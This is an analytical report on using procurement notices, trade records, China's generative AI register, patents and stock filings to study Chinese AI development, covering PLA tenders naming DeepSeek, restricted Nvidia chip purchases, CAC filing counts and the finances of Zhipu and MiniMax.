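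The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw the report before publication but could not verify all the tenders it was based on.

Dozens of PLA procurement notices mention DeepSeek, but their share of the total is unknown because the available counts conflict. The Jamestown Foundation reports around 25,000 notices a day on the PLA platform, while CSET's collection for 2020 averaged about 270 a day. CSET did not claim that its collection was complete, and the platform may have grown since then, but a ninetyfold difference suggests that the two were counting different things.

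*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, cites procurement requests that name DeepSeek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a training system for cyber operations that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". The wording suggests that the buyer wanted a capable language model and used the best-known name. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-70B is probably a smaller model that DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama, since the company's main models are much larger.

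McFaul and Bresnick wrote that article to argue for tighter chip controls, shortly before a congressional committee discussed them. They state that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese commercial models, a stronger claim than the tenders they cite can support. They acknowledge that the documents don't show the scale at which the PLA uses American chips.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that in other cases the chip could be identified from the technical specifications. This can work if only one product fits, but a buyer may copy the specifications of an Nvidia chip and accept a Chinese substitute.

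Both headlines describe the Chinese military as "acquiring" chips, but the text of the Tom's Hardware article describes about 500 attempts to get them. The records begin three years before the October 2022 export controls, so the total includes requests for chips that Nvidia could still sell freely to China.

These totals also depend on which buyers the analyst includes. The procurement chart in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* counted buyers on the Entity List (the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist), subsidiaries of sanctioned defence companies, and buyers whose names the official data concealed. A concealed name usually indicates a sensitive state organisation. The chart left out universities that do defence work but are not on the Entity List, though they appear often in other studies.

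### Award notices for restricted chips

An award notice that lists the product, price and seller is stronger evidence. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista found a record dated 21 October 2026 on the university's website showing that its management school had bought two Nvidia H200 chips from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology for 874,700 yuan ($123,000).

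The university also had five contracts that year for rented computing power. Its cybersecurity school awarded two of them in January, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan. Each covered seven months' access to a server with eight H200s.

The rental prices allow a rough check. Eight chips running for seven months come to about 41,000 chip-hours, so the school would pay around 10.8 yuan per chip-hour. Another government notice cited by Baptista offered the older H800 at 10 yuan. The similarity doesn't prove that the servers exist, but a much lower price would have been a reason to doubt the description.

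Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. In April Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800s, and in September Shenzhen University bought three H100s. The records contained little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. The year of purchase also does not show whether the chips entered China legally, because in January 2026 the US government began to allow some H200 exports to the country case by case. Separate restrictions on blacklisted universities remained in force.

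Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) relies on one award notice and links to an archived copy. The notice, posted on the government procurement website on 17 June 2026, lists a Tianjin company as the winner of a contract from the Shandong Computing Center, also known as the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan. The contract was for the RTX 5090, a graphics card, and the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, at a price of 148,500 yuan (about $22,000). Both products use Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips.

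The notice gave the quantity only as "one batch" and did not specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a US licence for export to China, or one of the versions that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Radio Free Asia's article pointed out both omissions. Nvidia launched the two products at about $2,000 and $4,000, so the batch probably contained no more than ten devices. The words "Blackwell" and "supercomputing centre" alone would suggest a much bigger purchase. The article itself mixes up the stages of procurement, with a caption that describes the centre as "still soliciting bids" in June, when it had already named the winner.

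C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million, between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. A table of examples shows the stage each purchase had reached. For instance, a state research institute had awarded a contract that included four A100s, while Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. More studies should label their records this way. However, the fact sheet does not specify whether the 56 chips include those in tenders without a winner.

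Restricted chips are harder to find in large orders, because the title may mention only a hospital platform and the chip may appear deep in a list of parts. C4ADS describes these chips as "often hidden inside large orders", but the form of the order is weak evidence of intent to hide them, since a hospital buying a whole computing system has an ordinary reason to put everything in one contract.

### Adding trade and ownership data

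Procurement records name the buyer and the last seller, but rarely show how the goods reached that seller. Trade records can fill part of this gap. They typically list the exporter, the importer, the declared value and a description of the goods. Data companies sell shipment-level records for countries such as Vietnam and India. A single customs code covers many kinds of computer equipment, so analysts usually have to search the descriptions, which the shippers write themselves.

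For an investigation with *The New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that would contain them, then looked for companies likely to be involved in the trade. One Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan with descriptions that mentioned restricted Nvidia chips.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combines the three types of evidence. Alongside the 56 chips from Chinese records, she identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. She also used corporate records to trace who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports she cites. She concluded that its owners may have ties to China.

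These three amounts measure different things, so they should not be added. The $1.7 million is the value of purchases in government records, and the $13.4 million is the value of goods that shippers sent towards China. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported. Even a link between Megaspeed's owners and China would not show where the hardware is now.

Kondi writes that her findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since she counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents. She is probably right, but the data can't show how large the undercount is. At about $30,000 each, the average price of the 56 chips, the 50 shipments would amount to some 440 chips, while frontier developers train models on thousands. Either most restricted chips are shipped without leaving such records, or there are fewer of them than many people suppose, and other evidence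 is needed to determine which.

### What the notices miss about the developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance are private companies and do not have to publish a tender when they buy chips or rent a data centre, so their largest purchases do not appear in any of these collections. McFaul and Bresnick note that, as far as they know, commercial developers, not the Chinese government, are building the country's most capable models. Technical papers and model weights offer better clues to which chips those models use.

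The public contracts are also small partly because of what the PLA chooses to publish. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that the most expensive AI projects were probably classified. The average of about $250,000 therefore describes only public contracts, and doesn't show that the PLA runs only small AI projects. But the lack of a large programme to train frontier models in the public records isn't a reason to assume that a secret one exists.

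The notices are more useful for tracking which finished models the PLA wants. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools. Its main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that promotes its use of Huawei chips. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, these companies can sell the PLA finished systems without DeepSeek's involvement. This also gets around a rule in many PLA tenders that bidders must have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met that requirement in 2024.

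A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders Reuters described do not establish this, though it may be true. Better evidence would be an award notice naming DeepSeek or a subsidiary as the supplier, or a contract under which DeepSeek's engineers adapted a model for a military customer.

Tenders are of limited use as an early warning because a buyer usually has to know about a model before asking for it by name. According to the Jamestown Foundation, procurement notices related to DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025, after the release of R1. A rise in requests that name a model is good evidence that it has become popular with the army, but by then anyone can already download and test it.

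## The Chinese government's register of generative AI services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can test most public chatbots before they launch, and it publishes the names of those it approves. Its lists have thousands of entries, from DeepSeek and Moonshot to companies little known outside China. The United States has no comparable public list.

### Who has to apply

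The main rule is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, known in English as the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

Services covered by the rule must register if they have "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". These categories include all typical chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor who interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. Some industry insiders reported that officials had also applied the rule to products meant only for business customers.

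The CAC keeps two registers of generative AI, and outsiders often mix them up. The older one grew out of a March 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed. The first public batch, of 30 algorithms, came out in August 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). In January 2023 a second rule extended the duty to register to "deep synthesis". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) defines this as technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (TechNode, 2023) reported the first deep synthesis list, with 41 entries, in June 2023.

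The CAC kept its register for deep synthesis when it started a second one for generative AI under the Interim Measures. The two categories are largely the same, so many products have an entry in both registers. The newer register is divided into filings (备案) and registrations (登记).

| Type of entry | What it covers | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis algorithm (older register) | A generating function, such as a voice generator | Largely a formality |
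| Filing (newer register) | A generative AI service itself | Provincial, then national, with tests of the model |
| Registration (newer register) | An application that calls a model already filed | Local and lighter |

The older register can list one model twice. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), both the "service provider", which offers a product to users, and the "technical supporter", which supplies the technology behind it, have to file. Baidu has one entry as a provider for the consumer version of its Ernie model and another as a supporter for the version it sells to businesses. Ernie Bot also appears in the newer register, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), so this one model has at least three entries across the two registers.

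Whether a service needs a filing or a registration depends mostly on who runs the model. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, writes that a company can register if it only builds prompts, workflows or an interface around a filed model. A company that fine-tunes a model, or hosts an open-weight model on its own servers for public use, will probably need a filing. Sabio's firm sells help with these procedures, but it has little reason to get this point wrong. A filing therefore does not show that a company trained a model from scratch, since it may have fine-tuned a downloaded model such as Qwen.

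English-language reports often use "filing" and "registration" interchangeably. For example, the 439 in MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) is the number of filings. There were also 233 registrations at the time.

### What the regulator gets and what the public gets

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out the procedure for the newer register. A company obtains a form from its provincial cyberspace office, evaluates its own model and submits documents and test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office sends the case to the national CAC for a second review. A company that fails at the provincial stage can revise its documents or its model and resubmit, while one that fails at the national stage must start the filing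 again.

The company must describe its algorithm and training data, and submit its data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It must also submit a security assessment, which companies applying only for registration can omit. It provides two kinds of test account, with and without its extra content filters, so officials can see how the model behaves without them.

The government publishes hardly any of this information. The first list, from April 2024, gave each model's name, company, territory and number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. A number such as "Beijing-MathGPT-20231016" gives the place, the product and a date. The older register has more detail, because companies must publish a short account of how the algorithm works and what it is for. Neither register gives a model's size, the chips used for it or its test scores.

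Scholars disagree about how much control the procedure gives the state. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang describes many companies as merely registering their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan thinks officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan's reading, at least for the newer register. All the insiders expected officials to care most about content security, meaning politically acceptable answers. A filing is therefore good evidence that a working product existed and that officials found its output acceptable, but it is no evidence that the model can write good code.

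### Growth since 2023

The CAC had accepted 64 filings by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024 (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). It added another 446 in 2025 (MLex, 2026, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*).

New filings were slow at the start of 2026 and then picked up. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists 48 for January and February. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 for May and June, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 for July and August. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), came out on 20 November and added 133 for September and October.

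| Total up to | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have recently grown much faster than filings, with 68 new ones in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. Registrations cover applications that run on someone else's model, so adding them to filings greatly overstates the number of Chinese AI models.

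The totals also seem to include services that no longer exist. Companies can cancel a filing, but the CAC apparently does not subtract cancelled filings from its totals. The 446 filings of 2025 exactly equal the difference between the two year-end totals, and the additions since June 2026 also match the later totals exactly. The figure of 1,245 counts the services the CAC has accepted since 2023, and nobody outside the CAC knows how many are still running.

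### Trivium's spreadsheet

The CAC publishes its lists in batches, which makes them awkward to search. The consultancy Trivium China compiled all the records up to April 2025 into one downloadable spreadsheet for *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, with the original Chinese beside a machine translation. It contains 3,739 entries, 3,234 from the older register and 505 from the newer one. The 505 must include registrations as well as filings, since the CAC had counted only 346 filings by the end of March.

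Trivium calls the entries "generative algorithmic tools", a deliberately loose term. Some are large language models, and others generate product pictures for online shops. The spreadsheet has 2,353 different company names, which Trivium guessed belong to about 2,000 companies after accounting for subsidiaries.

To find the serious developers, Trivium used a field that separates business-facing tools, which other developers can build on, from consumer-facing ones. This field appears to correspond to the legal distinction between technical supporters and service providers. Trivium kept only the business-facing tools, reasoning that a company with a strong model will want to sell access to it, while a company with only a consumer app is probably using another firm's technology. This left 1,104 entries from roughly 650 companies.

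This is a sensible first filter, but it removes only about two-thirds of the companies. Analysts in 2026 closely follow perhaps eight developers. Even if all eight are among the 650 companies that pass, they make up only about one in 80 of them. The design company Canva, for example, also passes because it has an image generator.

Trivium then had a DeepSeek model assign each entry to one sector, reasoning that a person's choices would be too subjective. A person checked 500 of the results, about 13%, and found them fairly accurate but not perfect. Trivium gives no error rate. If 5% of the labels were wrong, 187 entries would be in the wrong sector. That would hardly affect a category of a thousand entries, but it could make the count of 11 for agriculture meaningless.

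The largest categories were multimedia, with 1,114 entries, and general-purpose AI, with 939. Trivium treated both as "foundational" and concluded that Chinese companies were still competing more over core technology than over applications. But the multimedia category includes face-swapping and voice-changing apps, so this conclusion depends heavily on how Trivium defined its categories. Product names are also a poor guide to which companies are developing core technology. The Chinese for "large model" appears in 971 entries, but Trivium supposes that most of these are lightly adjusted copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama.

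### Counting entries as an indicator

Trivium also counted the entries of 20 well-known companies, including their subsidiaries. These are some of them:

| Place among the 20 | Company | Entries, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Alibaba and Ant | 66 |
| 2nd | Tencent | 52 |
| 3rd | NetEase | 37 |
| 4th | Inspur | 28 |
| 5th | Baidu | 24 |
| 6th | ByteDance | 20 |
| 7th | SenseTime | 19 |
| 8th | Zhipu | 14 |
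| 15th (tied) | MiniMax | 5 |
| 19th (tied) | DeepSeek | 3 |
| 19th (tied) | Moonshot | 3 |

An analyst who used this ranking in April 2025 to choose seven groups to watch would have picked Alibaba (with Ant), Tencent, NetEase, Inspur, Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime. Three of those are among the developers that matter most in late 2026, and Baidu was a reasonable choice. But the list omits Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and includes NetEase, a games and internet company that Trivium did not consider especially innovative in AI.

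DeepSeek and Moonshot come last of all 20 companies. DeepSeek's three entries would not have stood out among the lesser-known companies either, since the spreadsheet averages 1.6 entries per company name. DeepSeek's technical papers and its founder's interviews were far more informative than its entries in the register.

Counting entries favours big companies because they need entries for many products. Alibaba's include a logistics model at its subsidiary Cainiao, a customer service chatbot on its shopping site Tmall, a tool in its office software DingTalk that writes up meetings, an assistant for restaurants on its food delivery service and a generator of dance videos. A start-up with one chatbot and one interface for developers needs only two or three entries, however good its model is. Trivium itself warned that the number of entries is not a reliable sign of innovation.

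The choice of register also makes a large difference. Trivium found 41 entries for China Mobile and 38 for China Telecom, two state-owned telephone companies. In the newer register, Qian found three models for China Mobile and five for China Telecom, according to *China's AI Landscape*, her ChinaTalk analysis of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Her count is lower even though it is later, so the gap comes from what each of them counted.

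Local governments distort the numbers further by paying for filings. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000). Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For that much money, some companies will file a model they would not otherwise have launched.

Dates of entry look only slightly better than counts as an indicator of a developer's importance. Qian notes that Zhipu and MiniMax filed nearly a year before other start-ups, and both became important. But an analyst who relied on early filing would have ranked them above every other start-up, including DeepSeek.

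### What does not appear

A model family gets one entry, so DeepSeek did not need new entries for V3 and R1. Qian found that only a few developers refiled after updates, in 2022 and 2023. In 2025, new filings from frontier developers slowed while those companies were rapidly releasing better models. Someone watching only the register would have concluded that competition was easing.

The CAC does record some changes. Its notice for September and October 2026 mentions one, without naming the service in the text. The service may be Apple's, since a 9 November headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that the filing for Apple Intelligence now covered tablets and laptops. Such a change affects where people can use the service, but not how capable the model is.

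The register also omits internal use. The law firm Guantao's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* confirms that a company running a model purely for its own staff currently needs neither a filing nor a registration. Services for users abroad and military systems fall outside the register as well. A developer could therefore keep its strongest model in-house, or sell it only overseas, without appearing in the CAC's lists.

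The register omits some services that should be in it. In the first half of 2024, officials in Chongqing ordered several websites, including one that gave access to ChatGPT, to stop offering AI services without a filing or security assessment. A national campaign in 2026 had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), but that figure covers every kind of violation, so it is little help in estimating how many products lacked a filing.

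A rough estimate of the register's coverage exists for May 2024. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed the process. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. The CAC does not publish refusals, so an analyst who cannot find a company's model in the register cannot tell whether the application is stuck or the company never applied.

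The entries that do appear are late. Qian puts the usual review at two to five months, and it can begin only once the model is finished. In her data, for example, entries for applications surged about three months after the release of R1, and entries for newly developed models surged about six months after it. Beijing says it has cut its average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

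A service that the CAC accepted on 1 September 2026 would not have appeared in the national list until 20 November, about five to eight months after the company applied. Provincial offices announce their own batches sooner, so their announcements are more useful to anyone who needs early notice.

### Existence, place and ownership

The register works best for simple factual questions. If a company claims to run a public chatbot in China, an analyst can look for the filing, get the operator's legal name and location, and use those to find its company records. The search must be in Chinese, and Sabio warns that the official entry may use a technical name that differs from the brand.

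The CAC requires apps already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Analysts can collect these labels to learn whose models Chinese companies actually build on, which is rarely clear from press releases about partnerships.

The register also shows roughly where the industry is located. In Trivium's data, Beijing has 1,060 entries, Guangdong 735, Shanghai 616, Zhejiang 381 and Jiangsu 186, together almost 80% of the total. Qian later found more than 80% of entries in five provinces. However, these figures reflect where companies file, and subsidies influence that choice.

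Local officials often quote such figures, which are worth checking. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put Beijing's share of the country's filed models at 30% in January. By the end of February, the city had 216 of 796, or 27%.

State ownership is harder to measure, though the register provides the names to start from. Trivium ran the owners through Chinese state databases in bulk and checked only a sample by hand. It found ties to the state for about 834 entries, or 22%. Its definition was broad enough to include a company in which a state fund held a small minority stake, but it classed Huawei and ByteDance as private. Trivium's total of 75 entries for the three state telephone companies also doesn't match its separate counts of 41, 38 and 6, which add up to 85.

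Qian also concluded that private companies dominate both model development and deployment. Her data build partly on Trivium's, so her conclusion is not fully independent confirmation, but errors of the size visible in the spreadsheet could not turn 22% into a majority.

For each state-owned company, the analyst still has to find out who did the work on its model. The oil company PetroChina has a filing for a model called Kunlun, for example, but state media reported that China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped with it. When DeepSeek became famous, the electricity company State Grid announced that it would use DeepSeek's model to improve its own.

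## Patents and company filings

State Grid is also the world's sixth-largest owner of generative AI patents, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's latest count, *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026). DeepSeek is not in the top 25.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years, and in return the owner has to publish how the invention works. Patent databases therefore hold millions of dated technical descriptions with the names of owners and inventors. A single patent can reveal much more about a developer's hardware, partners and corporate structure than patent totals do, although totals get more news coverage.

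### How a patent search works

Patent offices sort applications into the classes of an international scheme, such as G06N 3 for neural networks and G06F 40 for natural language processing. A search by class alone also returns irrelevant applications, such as those for using a neural network to inspect factory welds. Analysts therefore narrow the search by looking for keywords such as 大语言模型 ("large language model") in the title, abstract and claims, which are the numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to protect.

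Patent totals depend heavily on the category. WIPO counted more than 435,000 AI inventions published in 2025, but only 37,808 in generative AI. Even the smaller group includes many generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, which account for about 18,800 inventions since 2014, compared with 20,900 for large language models. Vocabulary also changes. Every large language model is "autoregressive", meaning that it produces text piece by piece from what came before. But a search for that older term would now miss nearly all of them, because WIPO found only 557 inventions under it in 2025, compared with over 14,100 under "large language model".

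An applicant who wants protection in several countries must file in each, so one invention can produce many applications. Analysts group these applications into a patent family and count the family once, as WIPO does. Counting families makes countries whose applicants file mostly at home, such as China, look stronger than counting applications would, because a family with one application counts as much as a family with ten.

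The next step is to match the owners' names, because large groups file through subsidiaries and a company may appear under a Chinese name, an English name and a former name.

Analysts also need to separate applications from grants, since anyone can apply. In Chinese publication numbers, a final A marks an application and a B marks a granted patent. A U marks a utility model, a shorter-lived right that China's patent office grants without a full examination. WIPO counts a patent family from its first publication, even if no office has granted a patent.

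Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing. The Japanese company SoftBank filed almost all of its 2,985 generative AI patent families in 2023, but they became public in 2025. Applicants in China can ask for earlier publication, and Reuters reported in October 2025 on an application that a PLA university had filed that June. Still, most of the inventions in WIPO's figures for 2025 probably date from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

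### Who owns the patents

WIPO's 2024 *Patent Landscape Report* covered 2014 to 2023. In that period, inventors in China accounted for more than 38,000 generative AI patent families, or 70% of the world total, and inventors in the United States for about 6,300, according to Yicai Global's *China Filed Most Generative AI Patents in Past Decade, WIPO Report Shows*. The new edition, published on 14 July 2026, extends the count to the end of 2025. It adds over 43,000 Chinese families for 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total for those years. American output grew faster but from a much lower base, rising from about 1,185 families in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025.

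Japan's output rose from 398 to 3,835 over the same period. SoftBank accounted for all but about 900 of the 2025 total, and its filing campaign moved Japan past South Korea into third place.

The table below shows the eight largest owners, plus the other Chinese frontier developers that made WIPO's top 25.

| Place | Owner | Families, 2014–2025 | On the watchlist of eight Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
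| 1 | SoftBank | 2,985 | No |
| 2 | Tencent | 2,702 | Yes |
| 3 | Ping An, an insurer | 2,240 | No |
| 4 | Baidu | 1,902 | No |
| 5 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1,396 | No |
| 6 | State Grid | 1,144 | No |
| 7 | Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 | No (American) |
| 8 | Zhejiang University | 903 | No |
| 11 | Alibaba | 805 | Yes |
| 12 | ByteDance | 789 | Yes |
| 24 | Ant Group | 353 | Yes |

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are missing from the top 25 owners of generative AI patent families, where the lowest-ranked owner had 349. Three of the four make some of the strongest open-weight models in the world. State Grid published 853 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, more than any other Chinese owner.

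Age cannot be the main reason for the four start-ups' low counts, because SoftBank took first place with a single year's filings. Their youth does put them at a disadvantage, since the count begins in 2014.

### Why the strongest developers file so little

Some Chinese organisations have reasons to file patents that have little to do with the value of the invention, such as lower taxes. According to the *Glossary of Technical Terms* in MiniMax's draft listing document, a recognised "High and New Technology Enterprise" can pay corporate income tax at 15%, and the criteria include owning core intellectual property. The normal rate is 25%, so a company with a taxable profit of 100 million yuan would save 10 million a year. Zhejiang province alone had 13,191 certifications in 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. The tax rate matters little to Zhipu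 and MiniMax as long as they lose money, but the status also brings other kinds of support.

Local governments also paid applicants for each filing for many years. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications that year and for granted patents by 2025. Subsidies may explain much of the older Chinese total, but they are a weaker explanation for the 2025 surge, which came mostly from applications filed after the first deadline. Patent targets may have outlasted the subsidies, especially in the public sector. At least six of the 15 Chinese owners in the top 25 are state companies or public research bodies.

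Filing abroad is expensive, so WIPO treats it as a sign that the owner expects commercial value. Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions, and WIPO notes that Chinese applicants file mostly at home. That share will rise somewhat, because applicants often add countries later.

Many model developers have little use for patents. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, which WIPO takes as a sign that it relies on trade secrets and speed. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because the owner cannot see how rivals train their models. A developer that publishes its methods before applying for a patent usually loses the right to patent them. DeepSeek and Moonshot have chosen to build their reputations by releasing papers and model weights instead.

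China dominates generative AI patent filing, and IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) cites the new count as evidence of the country's "dominant position" in the sector. But patent counts are a poor guide to who builds the best models, since they put an insurer with 2,240 patent families far above OpenAI with 35.

### What a single patent can show

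Patents are more useful when an analyst reads them one at a time. Applicants must describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and in AI this sometimes means naming the chips. "The model was trained on eight A100 chips" is fairly good evidence that the applicant had access to those chips, though it may have rented them, while "the processor may be an A100" only gives an example of suitable hardware.

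Patents can also show what military researchers are working on, as in Reuters's review of filings from PLA-linked institutions. However, an applicant does not have to build or deploy the invention. Patents are probably most reliable as evidence of ownership and cooperation. An applicant needs its correct legal name on the document to enforce the patent, and a joint application by a company and a military university is better evidence of a tie between them than a visit or a shared address.

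Finding DeepSeek's intellectual property depends on matching several company names. According to the Chinese trade publication IPR Daily, which Jamestown Foundation cites, it comes from five companies: Beijing DeepSeek; two High-Flyer companies in Hangzhou, one of them for basic AI research; and two information technology companies called Jimi, one in Ningbo and one in Shanghai.

Only Beijing DeepSeek has 深度求索 in its Chinese name, so a search for that term would miss the other four companies. The two High-Flyer companies use 幻方, and the two Jimi companies use 积幂.

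To find all five, an analyst would start with Beijing DeepSeek's entry in the business register, note its owner and legal representative, and look for other companies under the same control. Chinese media had reported in March 2023 that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and High-Flyer's co-founder, controlled Ningbo Jimi. The analyst would then search the patent database for each exact Chinese name, group the results into families, and mark which patents the office had granted.

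Each patent's date and subject also need checking. High-Flyer was using AI to trade shares years before DeepSeek existed, so an older filing may concern trading or the running of a computer cluster. Jamestown does not give the number of patents. "Intellectual property" can also include trademarks and software copyrights, so the list of five may include some that own no patents.

### Business registers

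Every company in mainland China has an entry in a national register run by the market regulator. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha repackage the data, though foreign users can no longer access all of it. An entry typically gives the legal name, an 18-character identification code, the founding date, the address, the legal representative, the shareholders and the registered capital. Registered capital is the amount the shareholders have promised to pay in, which may be very different from the amount of cash the company has. Private companies can usually choose not to disclose their revenue and profit.

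Company registers are useful for testing claims about ownership. In early 2025, users of Chinese forums speculated that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek, partly because Beijing DeepSeek's office was on the same street as one of the academy's institutes. Jamestown found no evidence for this. The register shows that Hangzhou DeepSeek owns all of Beijing DeepSeek. The office address was weak evidence, since Google and Intel had offices at the same address.

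Founding dates can also expose mistakes. Jamestown reports that Beijing DeepSeek was among thirty main drafters of a national data security standard, which it counts as an early sign of official recognition, and dates its source to 21 March 2023. But it also reports that the company was founded in May 2023. The March date may belong to the plan for the standard, with the list of drafters added later. If so, the recognition came later than the date suggests, and an analyst would need to check the date before using it in a timeline.

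### What Zhipu and MiniMax have to publish

Stock exchanges require companies to disclose far more than the register does. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day, and both now publish accounts twice a year.

Zhipu's Chinese name, 北京智譜華章科技, and stock code, 2513, are safer search terms for its filings than its English name, which varies. The company took the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology in March 2025, and by August 2026 it was filing as Z.AI. GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025) calls it "Wisdom Map", apparently a literal machine translation.

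The figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, and other MiniMax filings.

| | Zhipu (million yuan) | MiniMax (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 724.3 | 79.0 |
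| Research and development, 2025 | 3,180.4 | 252.8 |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 953.9 | 116.6 |
| Research and development, first half of 2026 | 2,131.2 | 296.9 |
| Employees | 1,094 (December 2025) | 568 (June 2026) |

Zhipu spent about $317 million on research in the first half of 2026 (converted at the exchange rate in its announcement), slightly more than MiniMax. Its research spending was 84.4 million yuan in 2022, according to prospectus figures that GMT8 Press reported, and it rose 26-fold over the next two years. About 74% of its staff worked in research and development.

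Analysts most want to know how much of this money buys computing power. In discussing its 2025 results, Zhipu attributes the rise in research spending to staff and computing fees, but gives no amount for either. It paid all its employees, including those in sales and administration, 1,363.4 million yuan that year. Subtracting that whole sum from the research budget leaves at least 1,817 million yuan (about $250 million) for costs other than staff, most of which was probably computing.

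Zhipu's 2026 interim results also allow an estimate of how much its computing costs grew. The company reports that its "compute multiplier", the platform revenue it earns per yuan spent on computing for training and use, rose about 14-fold in a year. Platform revenue rose about 28-fold, from 29.1 million to 825.2 million yuan. Dividing 28 by 14 suggests that computing costs roughly doubled. Research spending rose by only a third. Zhipu does not explain exactly what it counts as computing investment, so this is only a rough check.

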